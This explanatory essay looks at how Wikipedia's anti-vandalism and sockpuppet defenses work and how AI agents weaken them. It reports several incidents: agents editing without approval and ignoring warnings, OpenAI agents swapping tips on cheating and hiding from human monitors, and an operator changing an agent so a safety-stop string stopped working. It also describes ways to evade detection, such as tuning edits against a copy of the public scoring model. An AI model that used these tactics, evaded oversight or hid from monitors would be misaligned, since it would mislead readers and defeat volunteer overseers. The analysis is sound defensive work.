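# What Wikipedia's defenses against manipulation teach about overseeing many AI editors

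## How Wikipedia oversees its editors, and what AI agents change

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. It opened in January 2001 and now has more than 67 million articles in about 300 languages. Each language edition has its own editors and rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, a California nonprofit, hosts the site, but volunteers settle most questions of content and conduct among themselves. With a few exceptions, anyone can change an article and readers see the change at once, so oversight happens mostly after changes are published.

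In 2026, editors began to find AI agents among Wikipedia's contributors. An AI agent is a program built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that chooses and carries out its own steps, such as reading pages and saving edits. Its operator is the person or organization that runs it and can stop it. The term also covers whoever runs an ordinary account or a bot. Wikipedia developed its defenses to deal with people and simple bots, and several of those defenses depend on limits that people have and AI agents lack.

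### The working parts

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of a page in a public history that lists who made each change and when. Any editor can restore an earlier version, which undoes all the changes made after it. Editors call this a revert.

Every article also has a talk page, where editors argue about its content. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) points out that a talk page is technically an ordinary wiki page, so a malicious user can alter someone else's comment as easily as an article. The page's public history exposes the tampering. Editors try to reach consensus, which on Wikipedia means weighing arguments against written policy rather than simply counting votes. In principle, one account with a good source should prevail over ten accounts that repeat a bad argument.

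*Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia (2019)* describes patrollers as users who check recent changes and new pages, largely by hand, for vandalism and other breaches of the community's norms. The community also chooses experienced volunteers as administrators, who can delete a page, protect it so that fewer people can edit it, or block an account from editing. The policy on Wikipedia's administrators page bars them from using these tools to gain advantage in a dispute. English Wikipedia has about 800 administrators. The Arbitration Committee, a dozen or so elected editors, imposes binding decisions when discussion, mediation and administrators have all failed to resolve a dispute.

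Bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002, and according to Geiger they made about 16% of all edits to English Wikipedia around 2010. An approved bot is an automated account that the community has tested and authorized for one stated task under a named operator account. *ORES (2019)*, a paper on a machine-learning service that scores Wikipedia edits, credits the approval process with keeping conflicts between bots infrequent. Once an approved bot's account carries the bot flag, its edits no longer appear in the lists of recent changes, so editors do not review them.

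### One bad edit, from saving to repair

*The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Ribes, 2010) reconstructs how English Wikipedia came to ban one vandal. *Add notes on "Banning of a vandal"* (Vaseva, 2019) excerpts the passages that show who did what.

Bots scan every Wikipedia edit and revert blatant vandalism within moments. The remaining edits go into a queue in Huggle, a program that patrollers run on their own computers. Huggle ranks edits by how suspicious they look. Large deletions move up the queue, edits by unregistered users rank above those by registered users, and edits by anyone with earlier warnings go to the top. A patroller compares the text before and after the change and can, with one click, revert the edit and post a warning on the user's talk page.

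If the user continues, other patrollers see the earlier warning and add another. In the case Geiger and Ribes followed, a green "1" beside the article's name showed that the user had received a first warning. Administrators generally do not block users with fewer than four warnings. After enough warnings, a patroller reports the user on a noticeboard, and Huggle attaches the earlier edits as evidence. An administrator reads the report and decides whether to block the user. In the case Geiger and Ribes followed, a bot then removed a leftover report.

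No patroller in this chain needs to know anything about the article's subject. Each one judges a single edit, and the next can see the earlier judgments in the count of warnings. The tools have changed since 2010, but English Wikipedia still uses the four-step warnings. The warnings are tied to an account or a network address, however, so a vandal who returns under a new one starts again with none.

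### Four problems

Vandalism is editing meant to damage the encyclopedia. One well-known vandal moved thousands of articles to new titles that ended in "on wheels".

A sockpuppet is an account used deceptively by someone who also controls another account. For example, an editor who loses an argument on a talk page might come back under a second name to agree with themselves. Editors may have a second account if they don't use it to deceive, and plenty openly keep one for a bot.

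Wikipedia's terms of use require anyone who is paid to edit to disclose their employer, client and affiliation. Editing for pay without this disclosure is called undisclosed paid editing. For example, a public relations firm's employee breaks this rule by removing mention of a lawsuit from the article about a client without disclosing the firm or the client, even if every remaining sentence is true.

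In an edit war, editors who disagree repeatedly revert each other instead of discussing the change. Reverting repairs vandalism, but it prolongs a dispute between editors. Geiger recounts an odd edit war from November 2006, when an administrator, Tawker, entered the bot AntiVandalBot as a candidate for the Arbitration Committee. An editor removed the bot's candidate statement, and the bot restored it, treating the removal as vandalism. A second editor deleted it again, and Tawker restored it from a personal account.

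### What the defenses assume about cost

Ciffolilli (2003), in *Phantom authority, self-selective recruitment and retention of members in virtual communities*, used transaction costs, the time and trouble that any exchange takes, to explain how an open encyclopedia survives vandalism. Because the software stores every version, one click undoes an unwanted change, so Ciffolilli argued that vandals lose far more time and reputation by defacing a page than anyone else loses by restoring it. Most vandals give up. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Collaboration in Wikipedia* (2014) offers a compatible view in one of its two readings of a formal model, which associates vandalism with high effort and its correction with lower effort.

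The argument accounts for the effort of undoing damage but largely leaves out the effort of finding it. In May 2005 an anonymous user added false and defamatory statements to the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler. They stayed up until September, even though an editor could have reverted them with one click at any time. Copies on other websites remained for three weeks after the correction.

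The defenses also rely on three other things being scarce. The first is believable new identities. Registering an account takes a minute, but building a convincing record takes work. English Wikipedia, for example, reserves some contested articles for accounts that are at least thirty days old and have at least 500 edits. The second is distinct writing styles, because a person who runs five accounts tends to use the same phrases and habits in all of them. The third is attention, because a person who wants to wear down opponents on a talk page has to spend hours arguing there.

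AI agents change all of these, though not equally. A revert still takes one click, but deciding whether to revert takes more work. A patroller can spot a blanked page at a glance. To check four fluent paragraphs with plausible citations, somebody has to open the sources, while the agent may have written them in seconds.

The best evidence on this balance comes from people using AI in good faith. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies WikiVault, a tool that Korean Wikipedia's community built, mostly for translating English articles with a language model. In its first ten months, only 55 editors used it, about 0.1% of those active. They created 7,607 articles, 11% of all new ones, and supplied 27% of all added text. Although nearly 80% of them had made more than 1,000 edits before first using the tool, review fell behind. One editor said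 they usually published the output straight away and checked it later. Another counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Volunteers formed a team to work through the backlog, and in February 2026 the community set a daily limit on each user.

A backlog doesn't show how many edits contain errors, and Korean Wikipedia, with roughly 500 active editors in a typical week, has fewer reviewers than larger editions. But the Korean editors who used the tool were mostly experienced, and the software tagged every edit they made with it. Reviewers facing undeclared AI agents have neither advantage.

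AI agents also make believable identities easier to build. Giving fifty accounts 500 edits each takes 25,000 edits, which at two minutes apiece is more than 800 hours of a person's time. With AI agents, the main expense is computing, although the thirty-day wait remains. Writing style also becomes a weaker clue to whether accounts share an operator. An operator can instruct each agent to write differently, and agents with unrelated operators may sound alike because they run on the same model.

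The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent of that name that took up people's attention after it was blocked in March 2026. Somebody had to read the long replies it posted on its talk page and then its conduct complaint against a human editor, which cited Wikipedia's policies on civility, harassment and personal attacks. The agent had also edited at a human pace, so rules against high-speed automated editing would not have caught it.

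### Three cases

How much these changes matter depends on what editors know about the agents and on how the agents relate to one another. Most situations fall into one of three cases.

The mildest case is a declared agent with a known operator. TomWikiAssist fit this description only after it had begun editing without approval and patrollers had flagged its writing, when its user page disclosed that it was an AI agent. (That same month, English Wikipedia barred editors from using language models to write or rewrite articles, as Data Phoenix reported.) After the disclosure, editors knew they were dealing with an AI agent and who operated it, but it was still unclear how responsibility was divided between the two. The operator later told reporters that he "might have suggested" the agent's blog posts about the affair, according to Gizmodo.

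Undeclared agents with separate operators are harder to handle. On March 19, 2026, editors reported a suspected example, HermeneuticMind. According to The Wikipedian, the account edited a range of articles, ignored warnings, and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. The account became inactive and an administrator blocked it. Hundreds of such agents could overwhelm patrollers even if their operators didn't know each other or coordinate.

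Agents may also coordinate in groups. An operator may arrange this, for instance by running a hundred accounts that all defend a client's article. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence over a system by creating many identities that it takes for separate participants. But agents can also coordinate when no operator has told them to, as OpenAI's agents did on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that they made more than 15,000 edits there while trading tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. According to NDTV, OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment, which means that models behave in ways their developer did not intend. In such a case, an investigator looking for a person with a motive behind the accounts may find only a company that did not know what its agents were doing.

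### Four questions for every defense

The same four questions apply to each of Wikipedia's defenses. The block at the end of the vandal's story shows how they work.

- What signal does the defense read? Here it is a run of large deletions from one source, together with the warnings they drew. A weak signal produces false positives, innocent edits or accounts that the defense wrongly flags.
- What does it cost the attacker? A blocked vandal loses the account or address and whatever time went into it, which is often very little.
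- Who decides? Several patrollers judge single edits, and one administrator decides on the block.
- Whom does the sanction reach? It reaches the account or the address. The person behind it can come back.

The gap between an account and the person behind it is tolerable with human editors, because coming back takes effort and most vandals get bored, but it is wider with AI agents. When TomWikiAssist started posting on its talk page again, an editor pasted in a string of characters that triggers a safety stop in agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The string had stopped the agent once before, but this time it had no effect. The editor checked the agent's public code and found signs that its operator had changed it in between. Wikipedia's editors could block the account, but only the operator could decide whether the agent kept running.

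### Few overseers and many contributors

Overseeing many AI agents is similar to patrolling Wikipedia. A few overseers must judge many contributors by their visible actions, because they cannot inspect intentions. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)*, a legal analysis, finds that effective human oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another, and that poor understanding of how agents reach decisions makes it harder still. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation traced attempted edits to OpenAI agents that had neither disclosed themselves nor sought approval as bots (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). It warned that agents might make "misleading edits at scale", which volunteers would then have to detect and undo.

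Wikipedia's volunteers can see and control less than a company that runs its own agents, which can read the agents' logs and instructions and switch them off. But volunteers can restore almost any page, whereas *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that rollback may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action. A defense that works on Wikipedia only because damage is easy to repair may be of little use when, for example, an agent has already sent money.

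## Vandalism: filters, scoring models and quick repair

Quick repair suits vandalism better than any other kind of damage because undoing vandalism usually removes nothing worth keeping. Most of the work is finding it, and software does much of that before a volunteer looks. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a 2025 research plan on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, orders the defenses by speed. Edit filters can stop an edit before it appears. Bots often revert edits within seconds. Patrollers who watch recent changes take seconds to minutes, and whatever they miss stays up until an editor happens to come across it, perhaps years later.

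### Edit filters

An edit filter is a rule that the wiki software checks whenever someone tries to save a page. One filter might match any new account that adds a particular insult, and another might match the deletion of most of an article. Volunteers with a special permission, called edit filter managers, write the rules. English Wikipedia had 155 filters when Vaseva compiled the research notes *Wichtige Fragen* ("important questions").

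The notes also list what a filter can do when an edit matches it. The mildest filters only log the edit. Others warn the editor, who can still save it. The strictest disallow the edit and show a notice with an option to report a false positive. Managers test a new filter in log mode first to see which innocent edits it would have stopped.

When a filter disallows an edit, the vandal loses one attempt and learns that this wording doesn't work. But the filter keeps readers from ever seeing the damage, which none of the later defenses can do. However, it only catches patterns that somebody has already seen and written a rule for.

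### ClueBot NG: from a score to a revert

ClueBot NG is an approved bot that has reverted vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* explains that volunteers first sort a large collection of past edits into constructive ones and vandalism. For each word, the software counts how many edits of each kind added it. A new edit scores higher if the words it adds are more common in vandalism than in constructive edits. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, combines this score with other statistics about the edit into one number between 0 and 1. Older bots, which relied on lists of bad words and simple rules, caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism.

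The bot reverts edits that score above a threshold. Its maintainers set a maximum false-positive rate, the share of constructive edits that the bot would wrongly classify as vandalism, and the software finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. At the current limit of 0.1%, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism in a random sample of edits that at least two people had reviewed. At an earlier limit of 0.25%, it caught about 55%.

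It is easy to misread these rates, because 0.1% is a share of good edits and not of reverts. Take an invented day with 100,000 edits, of which 5,000 are vandalism:

| False-positive limit | Vandalism reverted | Good edits reverted | Share of reverts that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 95 | 4.5% |
| 0.25% | 2,750 | 238 | 8% |

The looser setting removes 750 more bad edits and about 140 more good ones. The balance also depends on how common vandalism is. If only 500 of the 100,000 edits were vandalism, the stricter setting would revert 200 of them and about 100 good edits, so a third of its reverts would be mistakes.

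To reduce errors further, the bot spares whitelisted users and accounts with enough edits and few warnings. It also reverts the same user on the same page at most once a day, unless the page is on a special list. The discussion in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) explains that this limit lets someone whose good edit the bot has removed make it again. One participant still worried that users would feel like "prey to a machine". A vandal can repeat an edit too, but by then the bot has left a warning on the vandal's talk page, and a patroller has grounds to treat the second attempt as deliberate.

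### What happened when the bot stopped

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the breakdowns as natural experiments. While the bot was down, the typical time to revert a bad edit almost doubled. Other editors and tools at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made in those periods, but they eventually caught up. In 2011, then, the bot mainly made repairs faster. Without it, readers saw damage for longer, but volunteers had enough spare capacity to repair it.

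That finding dates from a period when the bot reverted far more edits. In *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, the Foundation employee Samwalton9-WMF (2023) asked why its activity had dropped. The bot averaged 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, but only 150 to 200 from September 2022 to June 2023. Nobody established the cause. The maintainer suspected server limits, while Samwalton9-WMF suggested that edits might have improved or that filters and page protection might be stopping more vandalism. As far as the maintainer knew, nobody had retrained the model since the bot's approval.

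Over the same years, the share of the bot's reverts that somebody undid fell from about 16% to about 8%. Not all of the undone reverts were errors, since vandals also undo reverts. Early data on Wikimedia Phabricator from nine Wikipedias with such bots showed an average of 10%, with the same caution.

### The Foundation's models

ClueBot NG serves one language edition, while the Foundation built ORES to score edits for many editions. University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025) dates its use to November 2015. Patrollers' tools use the scores to highlight or rank suspicious changes, and people decide what to do about them, since ORES makes no edits itself. ORES needs a separate model for each language, with lists of bad and informal words that somebody has to compile.

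The successors to ORES are the revert-risk models, which estimate the probability that other editors will revert an edit. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained one on six months of edits in 47 languages and tested it on the following week. The model uses data about the edit and the user, along with a language model that compares the text before and after the change. Given one edit that editors reverted and one that they kept, it scored the reverted one higher 88% of the time. The figure was 84% for ORES and 75% for a crude rule that flags every unregistered user.

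A second measure better reflects patrollers' work. When each model is set to catch three quarters of the edits that editors reverted, editors had reverted 28% of the edits the new model flags and 22% of those ORES flags. Editors reverted about 7% of all edits in the test, so patrollers using the new model would check roughly 190 of every 1,000 edits to find 52 of the 70 bad ones. They wouldn't have to read the other 810, but a program that automatically reverted all 190 would do far more harm than good, because it would undo roughly 140 edits that editors had kept.

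Automatic reverts therefore need a much higher threshold than a reading list does. Automoderator, the Foundation's own tool for automatic reverts, uses the same kind of score. According to MediaWiki's *Moderator Tools/Automoderator*, the software scores every edit to an article, and a system account reverts those above a threshold that the wiki's administrators set. The setup instructions on Wikimedia Phabricator recommend starting at a value such as 0.99 and lowering it while checking for false positives. Chris Albon, who has directed machine learning at the Foundation, recalled a threshold of about 0.985 on Turkish Wikipedia and gave swear words as an example of what the tool should remove. Like ClueBot NG, Automoderator lets people overrule it in some cases. Its code, shown in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, skips edits that undo one of its own reverts, as well as newly created pages.

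A test in early 2026 showed how much harm a badly chosen threshold can do. Foundation staff had estimated that Automoderator would have an error rate of about 1% at a threshold of 0.87. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* applied that threshold to 4,508 edits made on Simple English Wikipedia in the last week of January. The wiki's existing bot had reverted about 32 of them. Automoderator would have reverted about 580, including 28 of those 32.

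All of the wiki's editors and bots together had reverted only 509 edits from that week. Even if all 509 were on Automoderator's list, the tool would have reverted more than 70 edits that nobody else had reverted, or about one in eight of its reverts. Some of these may have been bad edits that everyone missed, but the staff didn't expect many, and concluded that a threshold estimated on Indonesian Wikipedia was probably wrong for this wiki.

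The staff also estimated how often the existing bots make mistakes by counting reverts that someone other than the original author undid. The rate was 6.2% for the Simple English bot, which is only about two of 32 reverts, and 1.7% for Romanian Wikipedia's bot. Both estimates are probably too low, because a newcomer whose good edit is reverted may leave without complaining, and the mistake then counts as a correct revert.

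Communities are adopting Automoderator carefully. Spanish Wikipedia has replaced its own bot with it. In May 2026, Italian Wikipedia was still running Automoderator without letting it revert anything, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Automoderator logs twice per edit in log-only mode* (2026).

### Patrollers and the backlog

Edits that score too low for an automatic revert can still rank high in a patroller's queue. Huggle orders its queue by score, and the Foundation has been extending revert-risk filters to more wikis for a moderator dashboard.

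When more bad edits reach patrollers each day than they can find and repair, the backlog grows daily by the difference. When fewer arrive, patrollers work off any existing backlog and have time to spare, as they evidently did after the outages of 2011.

Suppose that 10,000 bad edits arrive each day, automation handles 90% of them, and patrollers can repair 1,200. Automation leaves 1,000 for the patrollers, so there is no backlog. If arrivals rise to 100,000 a day and automation still handles 90%, 10,000 reach the patrollers each day and the backlog grows by 8,800 a day. After 30 days it contains 264,000 edits, which would take 220 days to clear even if no more arrived. To prevent this, the wiki would need more than eight times as much patrolling capacity, or automation would have to handle 98.8% of bad edits. Administrators could raise that share by lowering the threshold, but more good edits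 would be lost.

The figure for *r* also leaves out how many edits patrollers must read. At the 28% that Trokhymovych and colleagues measured, patrollers would have to open about 4,300 flagged edits to repair 1,200. A backlog is often invisible because, although English Wikipedia marks new articles as reviewed, an ordinary edit that nobody has checked just moves down the list of recent changes. On a little-used wiki such as DseWiki, where OpenAI's agents edited, *r* may be close to zero.

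### Fluent, sourced and false

The example assumes that automation handles the same share of the new edits as of the old ones. This is plausible for a flood of crude vandalism, because software scales well. Trokhymovych and colleagues' model took a median of one second per edit on ordinary processors, and an insult is no harder to detect when an AI agent posts it. But the assumption may not hold when an agent changes the date of a treaty, or adds a neutral sentence and cites a real book that doesn't support it.

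Edit filters have nothing to match in such an edit. Filter managers on English Wikipedia once drafted a filter against unflagged bots but dropped it because they thought a filter was the wrong tool. Warnings and disallow notices may even help an agent. A filter stops a vandal who wants to post a particular insult, but an agent trying to plant a claim can reword it and try again within seconds. Filters become useful once editors have spotted something that many agents share, such as a link to the same website, because a single rule then stops all of the accounts, whoever runs them.

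ClueBot NG's word counts help the agent, because the vocabulary of a good encyclopedia article lowers the score. The exemption for established accounts also helps. In about two days of logs from August 2023, the bot reverted 273 edits and left another 25 alone because the accounts behind them had made enough edits. The exemption is sensible for experienced people, but an agent can easily make many harmless edits before it does any damage.

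The revert-risk model has related weaknesses. Its most influential input is whether the user is unregistered, so an agent can avoid that signal by opening an account. The model counts the references an edit adds but doesn't analyze them, so it can't distinguish a citation that contradicts the sentence from one that supports it. It also doesn't cover new articles.

The hardest of these problems to fix is in the training data. The model learned from which edits editors had reverted. If editors missed a false but well-written sentence in 2022, it went into the data as an example of a good edit. A better language model trained on the same record would learn the same mistakes, unless somebody first checked a large sample of surviving edits against their sources.

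The usual statistics could also miss the damage. Wikimedia Phabricator's *What is the efficiency of Automoderator in countering vandalism on wikis?* measures repair times using a working definition of vandalism that covers only edits reverted by another editor within 12 hours and made by users with fewer than 15 edits who had started less than 48 hours earlier. This definition is reasonable for finding crude vandalism in a database, but it excludes a falsehood that stands for a month. Measured repair times could therefore stay excellent while subtle errors accumulated.

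Citations of retracted papers give some idea of how long respectable-looking errors survive. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) traced 845 problematic citations of retracted scientific papers. Editors had removed 55% of them and added a note about the retraction to another 12%, but 33% were still uncorrected. Most of these citations are probably not vandalism, since an editor may have cited a paper in good faith before its retraction. They are also easier to catch in one respect than sentences an agent has made up, because editors can look up a public retraction notice.

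An operator can also design edits to evade the defenses. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a vandalism model for Wikipedia's sister database Wikidata, warns that open code and data could help bad actors do this. The revert-risk model's code is also public. An agent could score its drafts on a private copy of the model and rewrite them until the score was low enough, which would be tedious for a person but is routine for an agent. Keeping the code and data secret would make this harder, but it would also stop volunteers and outside researchers from checking the models for errors and bias.

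Subtle edits also reduce *r*, because they take longer to check. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports university classes in writing Wikipedia articles, ran 3,078 of its students' new articles through a detector of AI text, which flagged 178. According to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, about half of the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing those 178. If automation caught only 40% of the 90,000 additional edits in the invented example, patrollers would face 55,000 bad edits a day instead of 10,000, and they would check fewer than 1,200 of them.

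### The cost to newcomers

Wikipedia tried stricter filtering in the mid-2000s, when participation grew rapidly and its editors built bots and tools like Huggle. Halfaker and colleagues concluded in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013) that these measures had crippled the growth they were meant to manage. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Bureaucracy as an Explanation for Wikipedia's Editor Decline* (2013), they found that the proportion of newcomers who were desirable was the same as in 2006, but a rising share of those desirable newcomers had an edit reverted in their first session. By 2015, English Wikipedia had about 30,000 active editors, 40% fewer than eight years earlier, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015).

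It is hard to say how much of the decline the tools caused, because other things changed in the same years. Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026), in *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, also list increasingly complex rules and an increasingly exclusive culture. They cite a study by Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), which found that reverts by experienced editors made newcomers less likely to stay even when the reverts were justified. If so, reducing false positives would solve only part of the problem.

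Halfaker developed ORES partly so that patrollers could explain mistakes to clumsy beginners and save warnings for vandals. It estimates whether an edit was made in good faith separately from whether it does damage. The later revert-risk model was meant to reduce bias against unregistered users. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' test, ORES flagged unregistered users' edits at 20 times the rate of registered users' edits, although editors had reverted them only 8 times as often. The revert-risk model reduced the ratio of flagging rates to 9.5. A version with no information about the user reduced it to 3, but ranked edits no better than ORES did.

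Some Wikipedias now give unregistered users temporary account names instead of showing their network addresses, which might have disrupted models that rely on this signal. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate the impact of temporary accounts on automoderator* mentions that a very early look at Romanian Wikipedia's bot found no change in the number of reverts.

Others have tried to help newcomers directly, with modest results. Zhou and colleagues review experiments in which invitations to a question-and-answer page called the Teahouse kept more newcomers editing, and a symbolic award on German Wikipedia raised the share active in the following month from 35% to 42%. A game-like tutorial had no significant effect. English Wikipedia assigns every new account a volunteer mentor. In their own study of newcomers who had asked a mentor a question, Zhou and colleagues found that 22% of those who got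 a reply edited an article in the next two weeks, compared with an estimated 20% without one. About a quarter of questions never got a reply. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* describes the Foundation's test of a prompt that asks inexperienced editors for a source before they save. The prompt lets beginners fix a problem before anyone reverts them, but an AI agent can supply a plausible reference on request.

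Stricter thresholds aimed at AI agents would also affect the same newcomers. To a scoring model, a person's first edits look much like those of an agent on a new account, and the agent's operator can wait until the account looks established. Patrollers also start out as newcomers, so a wiki that reduces *a* this year by turning more newcomers away may have a lower *r* a few years later.

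## Sockpuppets: working out which accounts share an operator

Filters and scoring models check edits one at a time, so they can miss a deception that appears only when somebody compares accounts. Suppose three accounts each post a polite comment in favor of deleting an article. Each comment is acceptable by itself, but if one person wrote all three, a single opinion looks like a majority. Blocked editors also use sockpuppets to return with a clean record, which lasts until somebody connects the new account to the old one.

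Wikipedia's policy on multiple accounts also prohibits editors from keeping one account for good work and another for vandalism, or logging out to make a comment look like a stranger's. Editors may abandon an old account and start a new one, but not to escape scrutiny.

### From a report to a block

Suppose an administrator has blocked account A for repeatedly adding an invented award to an actor's biography. A week later, account B adds the same award. An editor who notices can open a case on Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page. The case goes under the older account's name, and the report must link to particular edits that suggest a connection. In *How to file a good SPI*, the volunteer investigator Blablubbs asks for links to two edits and a short explanation rather than a long description of somebody's habits. The reporter normally doesn't notify the accused, presumably because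 a guilty user could change tactics.

A clerk (an experienced volunteer who keeps the cases in order) or an administrator then compares the accounts' behavior, such as which pages they edit, when they edit and how they phrase things. Wikipedia's guide to dealing with sockpuppets calls this comparison the most important tool for reaching a decision. If B has copied A's sentence, including the spelling mistake, an administrator can block B without any technical check.

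When the behavior leaves doubt, anyone can ask for a CheckUser to look at the case. CheckUser is a restricted tool that compares the network and browser data behind accounts, and the trusted volunteers who have access to it are also called CheckUsers. Wikipedia's *Sockpuppet investigations/SPI/Guide to filing cases* gives two common reasons for a request. The behavioral evidence may be suggestive but too weak to justify a block, or the reporter may suspect sleepers, which are other accounts the same person is holding in reserve.

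A clerk endorses or declines the request, and a CheckUser then decides independently whether to run the check. CheckUsers turn down requests without behavioral evidence and requests from editors who want to be checked to prove their innocence.

The CheckUser reports the result as a grade. "Confirmed" means the accounts belong to the same user. "Likely", "possible" and "unlikely" indicate decreasing confidence, and the remaining grades are "unrelated" and "inconclusive". Even after an "unrelated" result, an administrator can find that B belongs to A's operator if the behavior is convincing enough, since a person can edit from two connections.

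An administrator can then block B and any other accounts the evidence connects to A. A clerk files the case in A's archive, where the next investigator can compare account C with A and B.

Human judgment is the slowest part of this process. On December 11, 2025, the investigations page carried a backlog notice and listed 35 cases that were still open after CheckUsers had finished their technical work. The oldest dated from August. In 25 of the 35, one of two volunteers had made the latest official edit. Some other cases closed within minutes, so decisions can be quick when the evidence is plain.

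### What CheckUser can and can't show

According to Wikimedia's CheckUser manual, the tool shows the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) that an account has used, and all the accounts that have edited from an address or a range of addresses. It also shows technical details that a browser sends with each request, including the browser's type and version. If two accounts edited from the same address with the same unusual browser, one person probably runs both. But two students in the same dormitory could produce the same match, and one person could avoid it by using a laptop at home for one account and a phone on a train for the other.

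Blablubbs notes that CheckUsers can now sometimes obtain data on accounts that have been inactive for months or even years, but they are more likely to find nothing as time passes. Someone who reports a user for evading a years-old block therefore needs a case that is strong enough without technical evidence.

Under privacy rules, CheckUsers don't publicly connect a named account with an IP address except in extremely rare circumstances. Most editors therefore see the grade but not the data behind it, and have to trust the person who assigned it. As a safeguard, the software logs each use of the tool, and an ombuds commission can audit CheckUsers.

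An attacker can hide an IP address by relaying traffic through a proxy server. Administrators respond by blocking open proxies, which relay traffic for anyone. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) summarizes Ryan McGrady's study of more than 20 million entries in English Wikipedia's block log from 2004 to 2024. Automated blocks of open proxies have accounted for most of the activity since 2020. McGrady explains in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* that administrators' bots block these proxies preemptively, so the number of abusers has not necessarily risen as fast as the number of blocks.

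These blocks make cheap proxies useless for editing. They work less well against residential proxies, such as those used by the suspected AI agent HermeneuticMind, because an administrator who blocks a home address may also block an innocent household.

Investigations have traditionally begun with an editor's suspicion. In August 2025, Wikimedia Foundation developers began building a tool, since completed, that flags suspicious accounts to CheckUsers before anyone files a report. According to Wikimedia's *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers*, the tool uses signals of fraud and abuse. One developer declined to discuss some of its limitations in public. Secrecy makes the signals harder to evade, but it also keeps outsiders from easily judging how often the signals are wrong.

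### Temporary accounts

Until November 2025, English Wikipedia published the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in, so any patroller could notice that two insults came from the same or neighboring addresses. On November 4, the site began giving these editors temporary accounts with names such as ~2025-82295-62. Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) report in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* that more than a thousand other wikis had already made the change.

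According to Wikipedia's information page on temporary accounts, the site creates one when a person first edits while logged out and stores a cookie, a small file that lets it recognize the browser later. Further edits from that browser go under the same name for up to 90 days, even if the IP address changes. The person gets a new name after deleting the cookie or switching browsers. To slow down abusers, the software lets one IP address create at most six temporary accounts in 24 hours, at least ten minutes apart.

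Administrators, CheckUsers and editors with a special permission can still see the IP addresses behind temporary accounts, which the site keeps for 90 days after each edit. Everyone else can no longer see them, but can look up roughly how many temporary accounts are active in the same address range. Temporary accounts also make some vandals easier to track, because a vandal whose phone moves between networks used to appear under several addresses and now keeps a single name until they clear their cookies.

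An editor who can see the IP addresses of temporary accounts may say publicly that two of them share an address if this is necessary, for instance to count their reverts together, but generally may not publish the address itself. CheckUsers also avoid publicly linking a named account to a temporary one, because everyone with permission to see temporary accounts' addresses could then look up the named editor's address. *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* (Sifaoui, 2025) describes a December 2025 update to Wikipedia's privacy policy that tightened the safeguards on disclosure. Editors may still use these addresses only to investigate abuse, such as vandalism, harassment and spam, and to enforce the rules against it.

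In *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis*, Wikimedia Foundation staff compared the 30 days before November with the 30 days from November 13 on four large wikis, including English Wikipedia. They reported no significant change in edits, registrations or total blocks. The share of blocks that fell on IP addresses went down, as expected when administrators can block the temporary account instead. But sockpuppets that nobody notices don't get blocked, so we can't tell from these early figures whether investigators now miss more of them.

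The limit of six new accounts per address per day is an obstacle for someone with one home connection. It is a much smaller one for an operator who rents 1,000 residential addresses and could create 6,000 accounts a day. AI agents could run all of those accounts, which a person would struggle to do.

### How ban evaders gave themselves away

Technical data is easy to change, so researchers have tried to measure the behavioral clues that investigators use. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied 8,551 pairs of accounts from English Wikipedia's past investigations. In each pair, a user had opened the second account after Wikipedia blocked the first.

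Half of the evaders returned within about five days. Their first accounts had typically lasted 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for blocked accounts whose owners didn't return. The evaders also swore less and chose fewer offensive usernames, and this subtlety is probably why they lasted longer. Their second accounts typically lasted only three and a half days.

Niverthi and colleagues then compared each pair with other pairs, in which the second account belonged to an unrelated malicious user who had joined at about the same time. They measured overlap as the number of items that two accounts shared, divided by the number that either had used:

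| What the two accounts shared | Same person | Unrelated users |
|---|---|---|
| Pages edited | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
| Words in edit summaries | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Words in text added to pages | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The choice of pages is by far the strongest clue that two accounts share an operator. Wikipedia has millions of pages, so two unrelated vandals almost never edit the same one, but a person who was blocked over an article often goes back to it from a new account.

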